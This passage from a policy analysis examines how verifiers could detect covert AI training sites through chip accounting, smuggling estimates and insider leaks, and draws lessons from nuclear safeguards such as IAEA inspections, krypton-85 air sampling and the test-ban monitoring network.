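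## Chip purchases and people as evidence

A training run needs chips that very few factories can make, and people who may talk about their work. Chip purchases and people can therefore reveal a hidden site to a verifier that has never looked at the building, whereas a radio burst can only be found by looking in the right direction at the right time.

### Counting chips instead of searching buildings

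Nearly all leading AI chips come from one manufacturer, TSMC, whose factories are mostly in Taiwan. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) lists two other bottlenecks: three companies make most of the fast memory that the chips need, and only ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. Huawei, which made about 6% of AI chips in 2025, has a separate supply chain.

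A verifier with access to these companies' records could compare the chips they have made with the chips it can find, much as nuclear inspectors account for uranium. If M is the number made, L the number the verifier has located and D the number it knows to be destroyed, the number unaccounted for is:

U = M − L − D

Hidden sites can contain at most U chips in total. This limit holds even if an operator splits a run among sites too small for satellites to recognise.

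Koopmanschap and Barten made this comparison with Epoch AI's data for the end of 2025. Manufacturers had made 20.2 million chips, and Epoch had traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that owned them. Of the rest, it attributed 1.12 million to China as a whole and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown owners. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace most of these too, which would leave "on the order of a million" unaccounted for, a figure based on their judgement rather than a count.

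The table shows what different values of U would rule out if each chip counts as one H100-equivalent. The last column uses the two-year limit that Rahman and Parshall consider plausible under a treaty.

| Chips unaccounted for | Share of 20.2 million | Largest possible run in 29 days (FLOP) | Largest possible run in two years (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 | 5% | 10²⁷ | 2.5×10²⁸ |
| 100,000 | 0.5% | 10²⁶ | 2.5×10²⁷ |
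| 10,000 | 0.05% | 10²⁵ | 2.5×10²⁶ |
| 1,000 | 0.005% | 10²⁴ | 2.5×10²⁵ |

A bound of a million chips rules out only month-long runs above 10²⁷ FLOP. A single site with that many chips would use over a gigawatt, so satellites would probably find it anyway. Chip accounting would add most for sites below about 10,000 H100-equivalents, which are hard to detect by satellite, but it would have to be accurate to one chip in 2,000.

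### How good the accounts are

The stock of chips has grown quickly since those figures. Epoch AI estimates that it tripled in 2025, so about 13 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were less than a year old. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, quarterly sales of computing power have been growing about 2.5-fold a year. If that continued throughout 2026, manufacturers would sell about 33 million more, for a total of about 53 million. Josh You's *Broadcom TPU shipments doubled to 2M H100-equivalents* reports that Broadcom shipped 2 million H100-equivalents of the chips it supplies to Google in the third quarter alone, twice the number that Koopmanschap and Barten leave unaccounted for. To keep U at a million, a verifier would have to locate 98% of the 53 million.

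U is a small difference between two large numbers, so a small error in either one can change it greatly. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* estimates sales from company revenues, analysts' figures and press reports, and most of its 90% confidence intervals span about a factor of two. An error of only 5% in the total would be as large as the entire million. The data also omit smaller manufacturers and start in 2022 for Nvidia, 2023 for Google and 2024 for the rest. A verifier that could read serial numbers at the factory would know M far more precisely, at least for new chips.

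Timing causes another gap, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* generally counts a chip when the vendor delivers it, and the recipient may be a company that assembles servers for someone else. Assuming three months between sale and use, Epoch AI guesses that 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents were running at the end of 2025. The other 4 million would have been on lorries, in warehouses or waiting for installation. At that stage, it is hard to tell an honest delay from a diversion.

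Knowing who owns a chip also does not show where it is. Five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing capacity at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI, so a verifier could account for most of it by auditing them. But if those firms had lost track of 1% of their chips, the 143,000 missing chips could perform 10²⁶ FLOP in about three weeks. Epoch's newer customs-based data give locations only by country, with 72% of the computing power acquired since 2022 in the United States and about 10% in China.

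### The case for tracking chips first

Scher and Thiergart would still rely more on tracking chips than on looking for secret data centres, because small, scattered sites are hard to find, and because chips are closer to the activity that a treaty would regulate and pass through a narrow supply chain. They would monitor data centres as a less reliable second method.

One plan is to locate chips once, through declarations and inspections or at the factory, and then make sure they stay where they are. Inspectors could start immediately by counting the chips in each data centre and installing cameras, if the host country let them in.

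Alternatively, each chip could prove its location by answering messages from servers around the world, signing each reply with a secret key. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so a chip that replies within 10 milliseconds must be within 1,500 km of the server. This could show, without anyone visiting the chip, that it was still in the right part of the world, but not that it was in the right building. Anyone who extracted the key could also send the replies from somewhere else, and Scher and Thiergart think chips need better protection against this.

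Seven of the eight proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten reviewed include a register of chip locations. They argue that if tracking worked from the factory onwards, a verifier would have to search for hidden chips only once, when the agreement began, because no new chips could reach a hidden site. Thieves might still take some chips in transit. Secret factories are not a pressing concern, since nobody can currently build a frontier chip plant covertly, and even a simpler plant would be easier to find than the data centres it supplied.

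Chip tracking is weakest for chips that manufacturers sold before it began. An operator who expected a treaty could set some aside, and old sales records may not show where they went. Hidden chips become outdated, but they could remain useful for years. Epoch AI found that developers typically published the last frontier model trained on a leading chip 3.9 years after the chip's release. An operator cut off from new supplies might use its chips for longer, because it could not switch to better ones as those developers did.

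Better algorithms would make a hidden stock of chips more dangerous even if it didn't grow. If the computation needed for a given capability halved each year, 100,000 hidden chips could do after three years what would have taken 800,000 at the start. Koopmanschap and Barten also warn that training may become possible on consumer graphics cards, which their proposed accounts leave out.

### Chips that have already gone missing

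American export controls provide a real-world test of how well governments can track chips. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 290,000 to 1.6 million. The central estimate is about 3% of the world's stock and a third of China's.

Epoch estimated the number of smuggled chips in two ways. The first method started with the nearly 300,000 H100-equivalents alleged in court cases and press investigations to have been diverted or gone missing, then adjusted for false allegations and undetected smuggling. The second multiplied the number of sellers in China's grey market by the amount each one sold. The median estimate was 530,000 H100-equivalents for the first method and 700,000 for the second.

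The agreement is only somewhat reassuring, because both ranges are very wide. For the first method, Epoch assumed that investigators detect about a quarter of smuggled computing power, partly by analogy with detection rates for tax evasion and corporate fraud. The second method drew on an earlier model by the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. CNAS (2025) estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand chips were smuggled in 2024, with a median of 140,000.

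In one of the largest cases, Megaspeed, a cloud company in Singapore, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, but Nvidia could find only about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. The missing 50,000 would equal about 111,000 H100s in computing power. Nobody has proved that they went to China, and Epoch's model allows for the possibility that none did. C4ADS (2026), a non-profit that investigates illicit networks, traced the company's ownership and found possible ties to China.

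Another case suggests that inspections can be unreliable. A broker's $120 million order was big enough to trigger a visit from Nvidia staff to check that the equipment was properly installed. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as smuggled.

Smaller diversions are harder to notice. C4ADS found 50 shipments through Vietnam, India and Malaysia worth only $13.4 million in total, and says its findings almost certainly understate the trade. American officials have hidden tracking devices in some shipments, but BetaNews' *The US sneaks trackers into AI chips to thwart shipments to China* reports that buyers have learned to search for them.

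These cases cast doubt on the bound of a million chips. The top of Epoch's range for smuggled chips alone is above a million, and some smuggled chips may be among the 15.7 million that Epoch had traced to their first owner. But smuggled chips are not necessarily hidden from everyone. Reselling them is legal in China, and journalists found dozens of sellers because the sellers were looking for customers. The Chinese government could probably locate many of the chips if it wanted to. A secret state project, however, would not need to advertise, so investigators might detect far less than a quarter of what it acquired.

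### The people who know

A hidden site also needs builders, technicians, suppliers and researchers. Suppose that n people know enough to expose it, and that each has a small, constant chance r per year of giving information that reaches the verifier. If they act independently, the chance of at least one leak within t years is:

P = 1 − exp(−nrt)

This is the random-search formula again, but with coverage replaced by the number of people multiplied by how long they keep the secret. Nobody has measured r for secret data centres, so the table uses two illustrative values.

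| People who know | Chance of a leak in two years if r is 0.1% | If r is 0.01% |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 4% | 0.4% |
| 100 | 18% | 2% |
| 1,000 | 86% | 18% |
| 5,000 | over 99% | 63% |

The risk of a leak comes mostly from the preparations, because the run itself can be short. With 1,000 people and r at 0.1%, the chance of a leak is 8% during a 29-day run but 92% during two and a half years of construction. A verifier might therefore hear about a site before it starts work. Splitting the run among several sites would not help the operator, because each site needs its own technicians and guards.

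The formula's weakest assumption is that each person's chance of leaking is independent of everyone else's. Everyone at a site works under the same security service and hears the same threats, so if one person is afraid to talk, the others probably are too. Suppose that r is 0.2% at half of all projects and zero at the rest. The average is still 0.1%, but the chance of a leak from 1,000 people in two years falls from 86% to 49%. Waiting longer can't raise it above 50%, just as more satellite passes can't reveal a site in a permanent blind spot.

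The number of people who know that a site is undeclared is also uncertain. An electrician may notice thousands of servers without learning that nobody declared them, and an operator can tell most of the staff that the work is legal. Small sites are even harder to detect because they employ fewer people and leave fewer traces in public records, as Koopmanschap and Barten point out.

A verifier can try to raise r, the chance that any one person leaks in a given year. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and staff interviews to be effective, and note that both have strong precedents. Five of the eight proposals include protection for whistleblowers, and four include interviews or human intelligence. With 1,000 people and r at 0.01%, a programme that doubled r would raise the chance of a leak within two years from 18% to 33%. Intelligence services can recruit an insider or intercept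 messages instead of waiting for a volunteer. But they may be unwilling to share what they learn with an international inspectorate if doing so would expose the source.

### The dispute over AI 2040

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project, a group known for its forecasts, published *AI 2040: Plan A*, a scenario meant as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the United States and China take joint control of the chip supply and move existing chips into data centres that both can audit. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), the group estimates that the two countries could locate 98.5% of existing chips. Most are in data centres too large to hide, and customer records would lead to most of the others.

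One branch of the scenario includes a covert project with about 500,000 H100-equivalents, only 0.25% of the 200 million projected by the start of 2029. Accounts that covered 98.5% of chips could easily miss it. The authors also gave a well-run Chinese effort to divert chips, starting a year before the deal, an 80% chance of acquiring between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI computing capacity without leaving the United States clear proof.

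They do not think this would ruin the agreement, because a project with so little computing power would progress slowly. Astral Codex Ten reports their estimate that it would take more than a decade to produce a decisive advantage. In an online discussion, one of the authors said that a project of this size would very likely be discovered in that time. The author was more confident about 2040, by which point the scenario has reliable lie detectors and better ways to verify what chips are doing.

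A critic in the same discussion was less worried about covert projects and put the chance that espionage would expose one at over 70%. The critic was considering a different plan, in which the great powers dismantle the chip supply chain, and expected them to bomb any covert project they found, so neither would be likely to start one. Another participant disagreed, arguing that each country would still gain an advantage by cheating, however much both feared AI. A hidden stock of 100,000 chips might even be worth more under the critic's plan, because nobody else would have many.

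All of these odds are judgements. The authors say that members of their team had different intuitions about covert projects and that they remain very uncertain. The leak formula converts an estimate into a leak rate. For a ten-year project with 1,000 people, a 70% chance of exposure implies one leak for every 8,300 person-years of work by people who know about the project. No public data can show whether that rate is too high or too low.

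The difference between "very likely" detection and a 70% chance of it may also matter less than how much a government wants to cheat. At 70%, a government should expect to lose by cheating if the gain is less than 2.3 times the penalty. At 90%, that is true for gains up to nine times the penalty. These figures assume that detection takes the gain away, but discovery in the ninth year of a ten-year project might come too late to do that.

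### Changing where the search starts

Chip records and informants can greatly change the prior for a search. In the earlier example, one of 20,000 candidate sites was in violation, and a site flagged by a wide-area check had only a 0.3% chance of being that one. Suppose shipping records show that the missing chips went to an industrial district with 200 of those candidates. A building there flagged by the same check would have a 23% chance of being the site in violation, which is high enough to send inspectors.

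Accounting for chips also limits how many violators there can be. If a million chips are missing, there are at most 100 hidden sites with 10,000 chips each. If the verifier then finds 900,000 of them, there are at most ten. Each remaining suspect is now less likely to be guilty, so a larger share of flags will be false alarms, even though the overall risk has fallen.

The absence of a leak is also evidence, but only about large projects. Suppose a verifier initially sees a 10% chance that a country has a hidden project with 1,000 people, and no leak appears for two years. With r at 0.1% and independent leaks, that estimate should fall to 1.5%. If half of all such projects never leak, it should fall only to 5.4%. For a project with 20 people, it should hardly fall.

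An operator can exploit a verifier that trusts purchase records and informants too much. The operator could route chips through a district it does not plan to use, or send false tips to waste inspections. The verifier should therefore reserve some effort for places that no record or informant has mentioned.

Even so, this evidence is especially useful against an operator who hides where the search is weakest. In the earlier search game, adding one place that was very hard to search cut the verifier's guaranteed chance of success to 2%. If informants and chip records had a 30% chance of exposing any site, independent of the search, the guarantee would rise to 31%. The gain would probably be smaller in practice, because the sites that are hardest to see are also likely to have the fewest chips and staff.

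## What nuclear verification shows

Inspectors and intelligence agencies have spent more than fifty years looking for nuclear weapons programmes that governments wanted to hide. No other search for something deliberately hidden has left such a full public record. For much of that time, inspectors relied almost entirely on deep inspection. Later proposals to search whole regions show how much that would have cost.

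### Accounting for plutonium and uranium

Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, nearly all states without nuclear weapons promised not to make them and accepted inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (Baker, 2023) reviews how these inspections work. Each state declares how much nuclear material it has and where. Plant operators keep accounts, and inspectors check them by counting, weighing and measuring the material. Seals and cameras show whether anyone has touched stored material since the last visit.

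The IAEA aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity" of nuclear material, which is roughly what a first bomb would take. For example, this is 8 kg of plutonium, or 25 kg of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. Inspectors usually come every one, three or twelve months, depending on how quickly a state could turn the material into a weapon. For the most sensitive material, the agency aims for a 90% to 95% chance of detection. Critics think a bomb could be made with an eighth to a half of these quantities, and that modern enrichment is too fast for the inspection schedule.

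Nuclear inspectors face the choice between breadth and depth even inside a single storeroom. Suppose it holds 1,000 cans with 2 kg of plutonium in each, and the operator wants to steal 8 kg. If the operator empties four cans, inspectors who open cans at random have to open about 440 for a 90% chance of finding an empty one, so it is better to weigh every can roughly. If the operator takes 80 grams from each of 100 cans, a rough weighing may miss the loss, but inspectors who precisely measure 22 random cans have a 90% chance of picking at least one with plutonium missing. The IAEA does both because it cannot know which method an operator would choose.

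As far as anyone knows, no state has tried to divert a significant quantity from a facility under these safeguards. The effort behind this record is large. World Nuclear News' *IAEA says in-field verification back above pre-pandemic levels* reports more than 3,000 verification activities at over 1,300 facilities and other locations in 2021, which took 14,600 days in the field. Baker puts the 2022 verification budget at about $150 million.

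### What the inspectors missed in Iraq

Before 1991, the IAEA did not check whether a state's list of nuclear facilities was complete, according to the Office of Technology Assessment's *Environmental Monitoring for Nuclear Safeguards* (1995), a study for the US Congress. Inspectors normally could not enter unlisted buildings, even ones next door to a plant they visited regularly. Iraq put prototype plants for making weapons material alongside its civilian nuclear facilities, which helped hide them and could share staff, power supplies and guards with them.

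Iraq came close to making a bomb, and its programme was discovered only because a US-led coalition defeated the country in the 1991 Gulf War. In the month before inspections began under the ceasefire, Iraq removed much of the most incriminating equipment and invented explanations for the rest. Inspectors sent dust from surfaces to laboratories, and the results helped disprove those explanations. More careful counting of the declared material would not have helped, but the IAEA could find the programme once it had the right to look for it.

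Iran, Libya and Syria also built secret nuclear facilities under the same type of agreement without the IAEA noticing. The agreements had this gap partly because their negotiators expected national intelligence agencies to find any secret plants. They also thought few states could build everything a weapons programme needed, and that no government would accept inspectors with the right to go anywhere. The IAEA could request a special inspection of an undeclared site, but it needed firm, specific information, and such requests were extraordinary. In search theory terms, this approach gave undeclared sites a prior probability close to zero and so put almost no effort into finding them.

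### What the Additional Protocol changed

In response, the IAEA drew up the Additional Protocol in 1997, a model agreement that states can add to their existing safeguards agreements. A state that adopts it must declare much more, including other buildings on nuclear sites, uranium mines, centrifuge factories and research that uses no nuclear material. Inspectors can visit these places at 24 hours' notice. They can also ask to take samples anywhere else in the country, but a state that says it cannot provide access may offer an alternative, such as a neighbouring location.

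Baker describes the result as a two-stage search, which involves finding suspected sites and then inspecting them. The IAEA does only the inspection stage well. It has no comprehensive method of its own for finding undeclared sites and depends mainly on tips from national intelligence agencies. In Iran, for example, inspectors took samples at three suspected sites, at least some of which other states had told them about. All three contained processed uranium particles that Iran struggled to explain.

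Ruling out hidden facilities has been slow even with these powers. The IAEA applied the protocol in 137 states in 2024, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. It concluded that all nuclear material was in peaceful use in 75 of them and was still evaluating whether there was anything undeclared in 61. Those 61 states were 45% of the total, about the same share as Baker reports for 2021.

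### Looking for krypton in the air

The protocol also allows, in principle, for sampling air, water and soil over wide areas, if the IAEA's Board of Governors approves. This would give the agency a first stage of its own. The most promising target is reprocessing, the step that separates plutonium from used reactor fuel. Schoeppner (2018), in *Remote detection of undeclared reprocessing*, cites a design for a plant that a state could fit into an ordinary factory in four to six months. It could separate a bomb's worth of plutonium each week, and satellite images would show nothing unusual. (Small data centres in existing buildings present the same difficulty.)

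Cutting up the fuel releases krypton-85, a radioactive gas with a half-life of 10.8 years. It does not react with other substances, rain does not wash it out of the air, and it is hard to filter. In the 1950s, British aircraft secretly collected air over the Soviet Union to help estimate how much plutonium the country was making. The method worked well because the atmosphere then contained little krypton-85 from other sources.

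Decades of reprocessing have built up a background of krypton-85 in the air. Schöppner, Walker and Glaser (2015) put it at about 1.5 becquerels (radioactive decays per second) per cubic metre in the northern hemisphere and 1.3 in the southern. A new plume has to stand out from both this background and fresh releases from legal plants.

The distance at which a sensor works depends on how fast the plant separates plutonium. Measurements around a plant in Karlsruhe, Germany, suggest that a sensor 700 metres away can detect the separation of 2 grams a week. The minimum rises to 40 grams a week at 5 km, 200 grams at 40 km (about one bomb's worth a year) and 1,000 grams at 130 km. Wind patterns also matter, and data from a plant in Tokai, Japan, give a minimum of 6,300 grams a week at only 60 km.

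These ranges are good enough for monitoring a known plant. Schoeppner calculates that two or three stations downwind could check that Israel's plant at Dimona or North Korea's at Yongbyon had stayed shut. A single sensor across the border in Jordan would detect a working plant at Dimona on about 10% of days. If the days were independent, the chance of detecting it within a month would be 96%, but the wind may blow the wrong way for weeks.

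### The cost of covering a continent

For a plant at an unknown location, the important number is its footprint, the area over which its plume is detectable. The table gives Schoeppner's averages for plants that release gas every day.

| Plutonium separated per day | Time to make 8 kg | Footprint today (km²) | Footprint 30 years after all legal reprocessing stops (km²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 g | 1 year | 850 | 18,000 |
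| 270 g | 1 month | 23,000 | 275,000 |
| 1,100 g | 1 week | 120,000 | 1,200,000 |

As plants get smaller, their footprint shrinks faster than their output, so an operator gains by splitting up a project. Fifty of the smallest plants would together produce as much as the largest, but their combined footprint would be only 42,500 square kilometres, about a third of the largest plant's. A slow plant gives the searcher more time, but not enough to make up for its faint plume.

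The chance that an air sample taken at a random place falls within the footprint equals the footprint's share of the region, so the formula for checking random chips applies here too. In a region of 10 million square kilometres, about the size of the United States, the footprint of a plant making 8 kg a month covers 0.23% of the area. About 1,000 samples, or 33 a day for a month, would give a 90% chance of finding it. Schoeppner's estimate is higher, at about 50 a day, and rises to about 150 a day for a plant making 8 kg a year. Taking 50 a day would give only an even chance of finding the smaller plant. Laboratories need 4 to 12 hours to analyse a sample with standard equipment, so 50 samples a day would keep 8 to 25 machines busy.

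Fixed stations would detect a plume sooner, but they would have to be about 300 km apart, so covering all land outside Antarctica would take around 1,500 of them. At the prices Schoeppner gives for similar stations, they would cost $1.5 billion to $3 billion to build and $150 million to $300 million a year to run. The annual running cost is one to two times what the IAEA spent on all verification in 2022. An operator could also use weather forecasts to release the gas on days when the wind would carry it between stations. Random sampling avoids this problem as long as nobody outside the inspectorate knows the day's locations in advance.

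Wide-area sampling has not become routine, in large part because of its cost. The Office of Technology Assessment expected wide-area air monitoring to be "very expensive" and thought sampling rivers looked more practical. A 1999 IAEA study, however, found that air samples were usually more likely to succeed than water or soil samples. The IAEA's field trials in 1993 and 1994 had focused on short-range sampling during site visits. The exception, according to *Wide-area monitoring to detect undeclared nuclear facilities*, was wide-area water sampling in Iraq.

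The operator could also try to capture the krypton. Engineers have designed systems that capture 99% of it, although no reprocessing plant is known to use one routinely and a new one might leak. If the system worked, a plant separating 1,100 grams a day would release as much gas as one separating 11 grams without it, and its footprint would fall from 120,000 square kilometres to less than 850.

### Reducing the background

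Much of the difficulty comes from legal reprocessing, which a treaty can change. In Europe, searching for krypton is virtually impossible while large legal plants are operating. Schoeppner estimates that if all legal reprocessing stopped, the number of samples needed would fall by about 60% after ten years and 90% after thirty.

American and Soviet negotiators used the same idea for missiles. Their first agreements relied on satellites alone because the Soviet Union rejected inspections. Later agreements added visits to declared bases, with a quota of between 10 and 28 a year, and left the search for secret bases to satellites and other intelligence. These agreements also made missiles easier to monitor by satellite. Baker lists rules that banned nets over mobile missiles, required some missiles to look different from others, limited where missiles could be, and required owners to open roofs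 so that a satellite could see inside.

An AI treaty could borrow this approach by requiring large legal data centres to be easy to recognise, or by limiting where they can be located. Satellite and electricity data would then flag fewer innocent sites, though small hidden sites would be no easier to find.

### The test ban's two stages

The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has the clearest two-stage design. The first stage is a worldwide network of about 300 stations that detect shock waves in the ground, sound in the oceans, low-frequency sound in the air, and radioactive particles and gases. The second is an on-site inspection where an explosion seems to have happened.

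Eighty of the stations sample the air for radioactive material. Planners calculated that this number would give 90% certainty of detecting an explosion equivalent to 1,000 tonnes of TNT anywhere on Earth. Forty stations are enough for radioactive xenon, the gas most likely to leak from an underground test. Xenon is detectable thousands of kilometres away because the forms that a test releases decay within days or weeks and never build up in the air. Krypton-85 becomes indistinguishable from the krypton-85 already in the air within a few hundred kilometres, so a fixed network to find it would need dozens of times as many stations. Laboratories can measure tiny amounts of either gas, and the difference in the number of stations comes mainly from how much of each is already in the air.

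Seismic stations also pick up background activity. The National Academies' *Research Required to Support Comprehensive Nuclear Test Ban Treaty Monitoring* (1997) warned that monitoring for weak explosions would mean processing many small seismic events from around the world.

The network also has to show inspectors where to go. Mykkeltveit and Kradolfer (1995) report that the negotiators aimed to locate an event to within 1,000 square kilometres, the area of a circle about 18 km in radius. That is about one half-millionth of the Earth's surface of 510 million square kilometres. Inspectors could then search the area for radioactive material, aftershocks and underground cavities, and drill for samples.

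The first stage works. It detected all six of North Korea's known tests, and its verification budget was only about $100 million in 2020. The second has never operated under the treaty, which is not in force because some of the 44 countries that must ratify it have not. Even if it were in force, an inspection would need votes from at least 30 of the 51 members of an executive council. A verifier for AI could likewise have good evidence against a site but no permission to enter it.

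### What a clean record proves

Baker compares the track records of agreements against the spread of nuclear weapons, agreements limiting American and Soviet or Russian missiles, and test bans. For each kind of agreement, the strongest verification system in wide use has no known major failure, and it detected the few serious violations that states are known to have attempted. Weaker earlier systems failed, most clearly the IAEA's inspections before the Additional Protocol.

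A few successes are weak evidence of a high detection rate. A system that missed 63% of violations would still catch three out of three about 5% of the time. The Additional Protocol has been tested even less, because Iran is the only state known to have pursued a weapon while applying it. North Korea's six nuclear tests are better evidence of a high detection rate, though North Korea announced them.

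A more serious problem with counting known failures is that the count leaves out violations that never came to light, so a system could miss many and still appear to have a perfect record. Baker acknowledges this but gives two reasons to think there have been few such violations. A state that wants a bomb for deterrence or prestige has to let others know about it, and new governments often reveal what old ones hid. South Africa, for example, gave up its weapons voluntarily and then helped the IAEA check its past programme.

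Both reasons are weaker for AI. A government could use a secretly trained model for research, espionage or cyberattacks without revealing it, and might gain more by keeping it secret. A new government could confess, but perhaps years after the model had been useful.

### What Baker infers for AI

Baker draws qualified optimism about AI agreements from this history, arguing that with enough preparation, the main foreseeable obstacles would be no worse than ones that nuclear negotiators overcame. The argument covers training on very large numbers of specialised chips and assumes that the chips have built-in verification features, such as a log of the chip's activity that would reveal any tampering.

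Much of the evidence is about what states will accept. Nearly all states disclosed the locations of their nuclear energy facilities, and the United States and the Soviet Union exchanged the locations of nuclear weapon bases, so states might also agree to disclose data centres. Baker roughly estimates that the direct cost of inspecting chips would be no higher than that of IAEA inspections. Strong verification systems also grew out of weak ones. The IAEA started with research reactors, and the two superpowers accepted inspections of medium-range missiles before long-range ones.

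Baker therefore recommends two preparations: developing secure and affordable ways to check chips without exposing their owners' secrets, and setting up a limited system early, with powers that officials can extend quickly when governments become willing.

The case is strongest for known data centres. The nuclear record is less encouraging for hidden ones, because the IAEA has failed to find hidden nuclear sites and still depends on intelligence from others to do so. Baker notes that governments gave AI security a fairly low priority in 2023, so they might tolerate less intrusion than they did for nuclear weapons.

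### Where AI differs

Nuclear work leaves a residue. The Office of Technology Assessment says that no industrial process can stop minute traces from escaping, and laboratories can identify less than a billionth of a gram of uranium or plutonium. This is why evidence remained in Iraq after it removed its machines. Inspectors who arrived late at a secret enrichment plant could still prove what it had done. A chip carries no comparable residue after a forbidden training run. Unless the chip kept a secure log, an operator could erase its memory and put it to legal use the same day, so inspectors who arrived late at a data centre might find no evidence of the run.

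The legal stock of chips is also enormous and growing quickly. Nuclear accounting already struggles with large flows. A plant that handles 10 tonnes of plutonium a year with a 1% error cannot account for 100 kg, enough for 12 bombs by the IAEA's measure. Chips are easier to account for because inspectors can count them individually and read their serial numbers, but even a 1% error would leave enough chips unaccounted for to run a large training run. Private companies also hold most chips and use them for ordinary business, whereas very few firms have a reason to own plutonium.

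Finally, experts can dispute the IAEA's figure of 8 kg of plutonium for a bomb, but the physics behind it stays the same, so the agency could use one standard for decades. The power needed for a given AI training run keeps falling, however, and so does the computation needed for a given capability.

Waiting for a failure before improving detection is dangerous. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) argues that methods of detecting nuclear programmes have improved in bursts after crises, while technologies that help to hide them advance more steadily. In its illustrative model, detection starts ahead of concealment, at 50 points to 20, but may lose its lead. The scores are assumptions, so the model shows how this could happen but is not evidence that it will.

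The delay after Iraq is better evidence, because six years passed between the discovery of its nuclear programme and the Additional Protocol. If chips improve at the yearly rate that Scher and Thiergart cite, a training run that needs 10 MW at the time of a similar discovery would need only about 0.6 MW six years later. The protocol also bound only the states that chose to adopt it, and in 2024 it was still not in force in 45 of the 182 states with comprehensive IAEA safeguards agreements.
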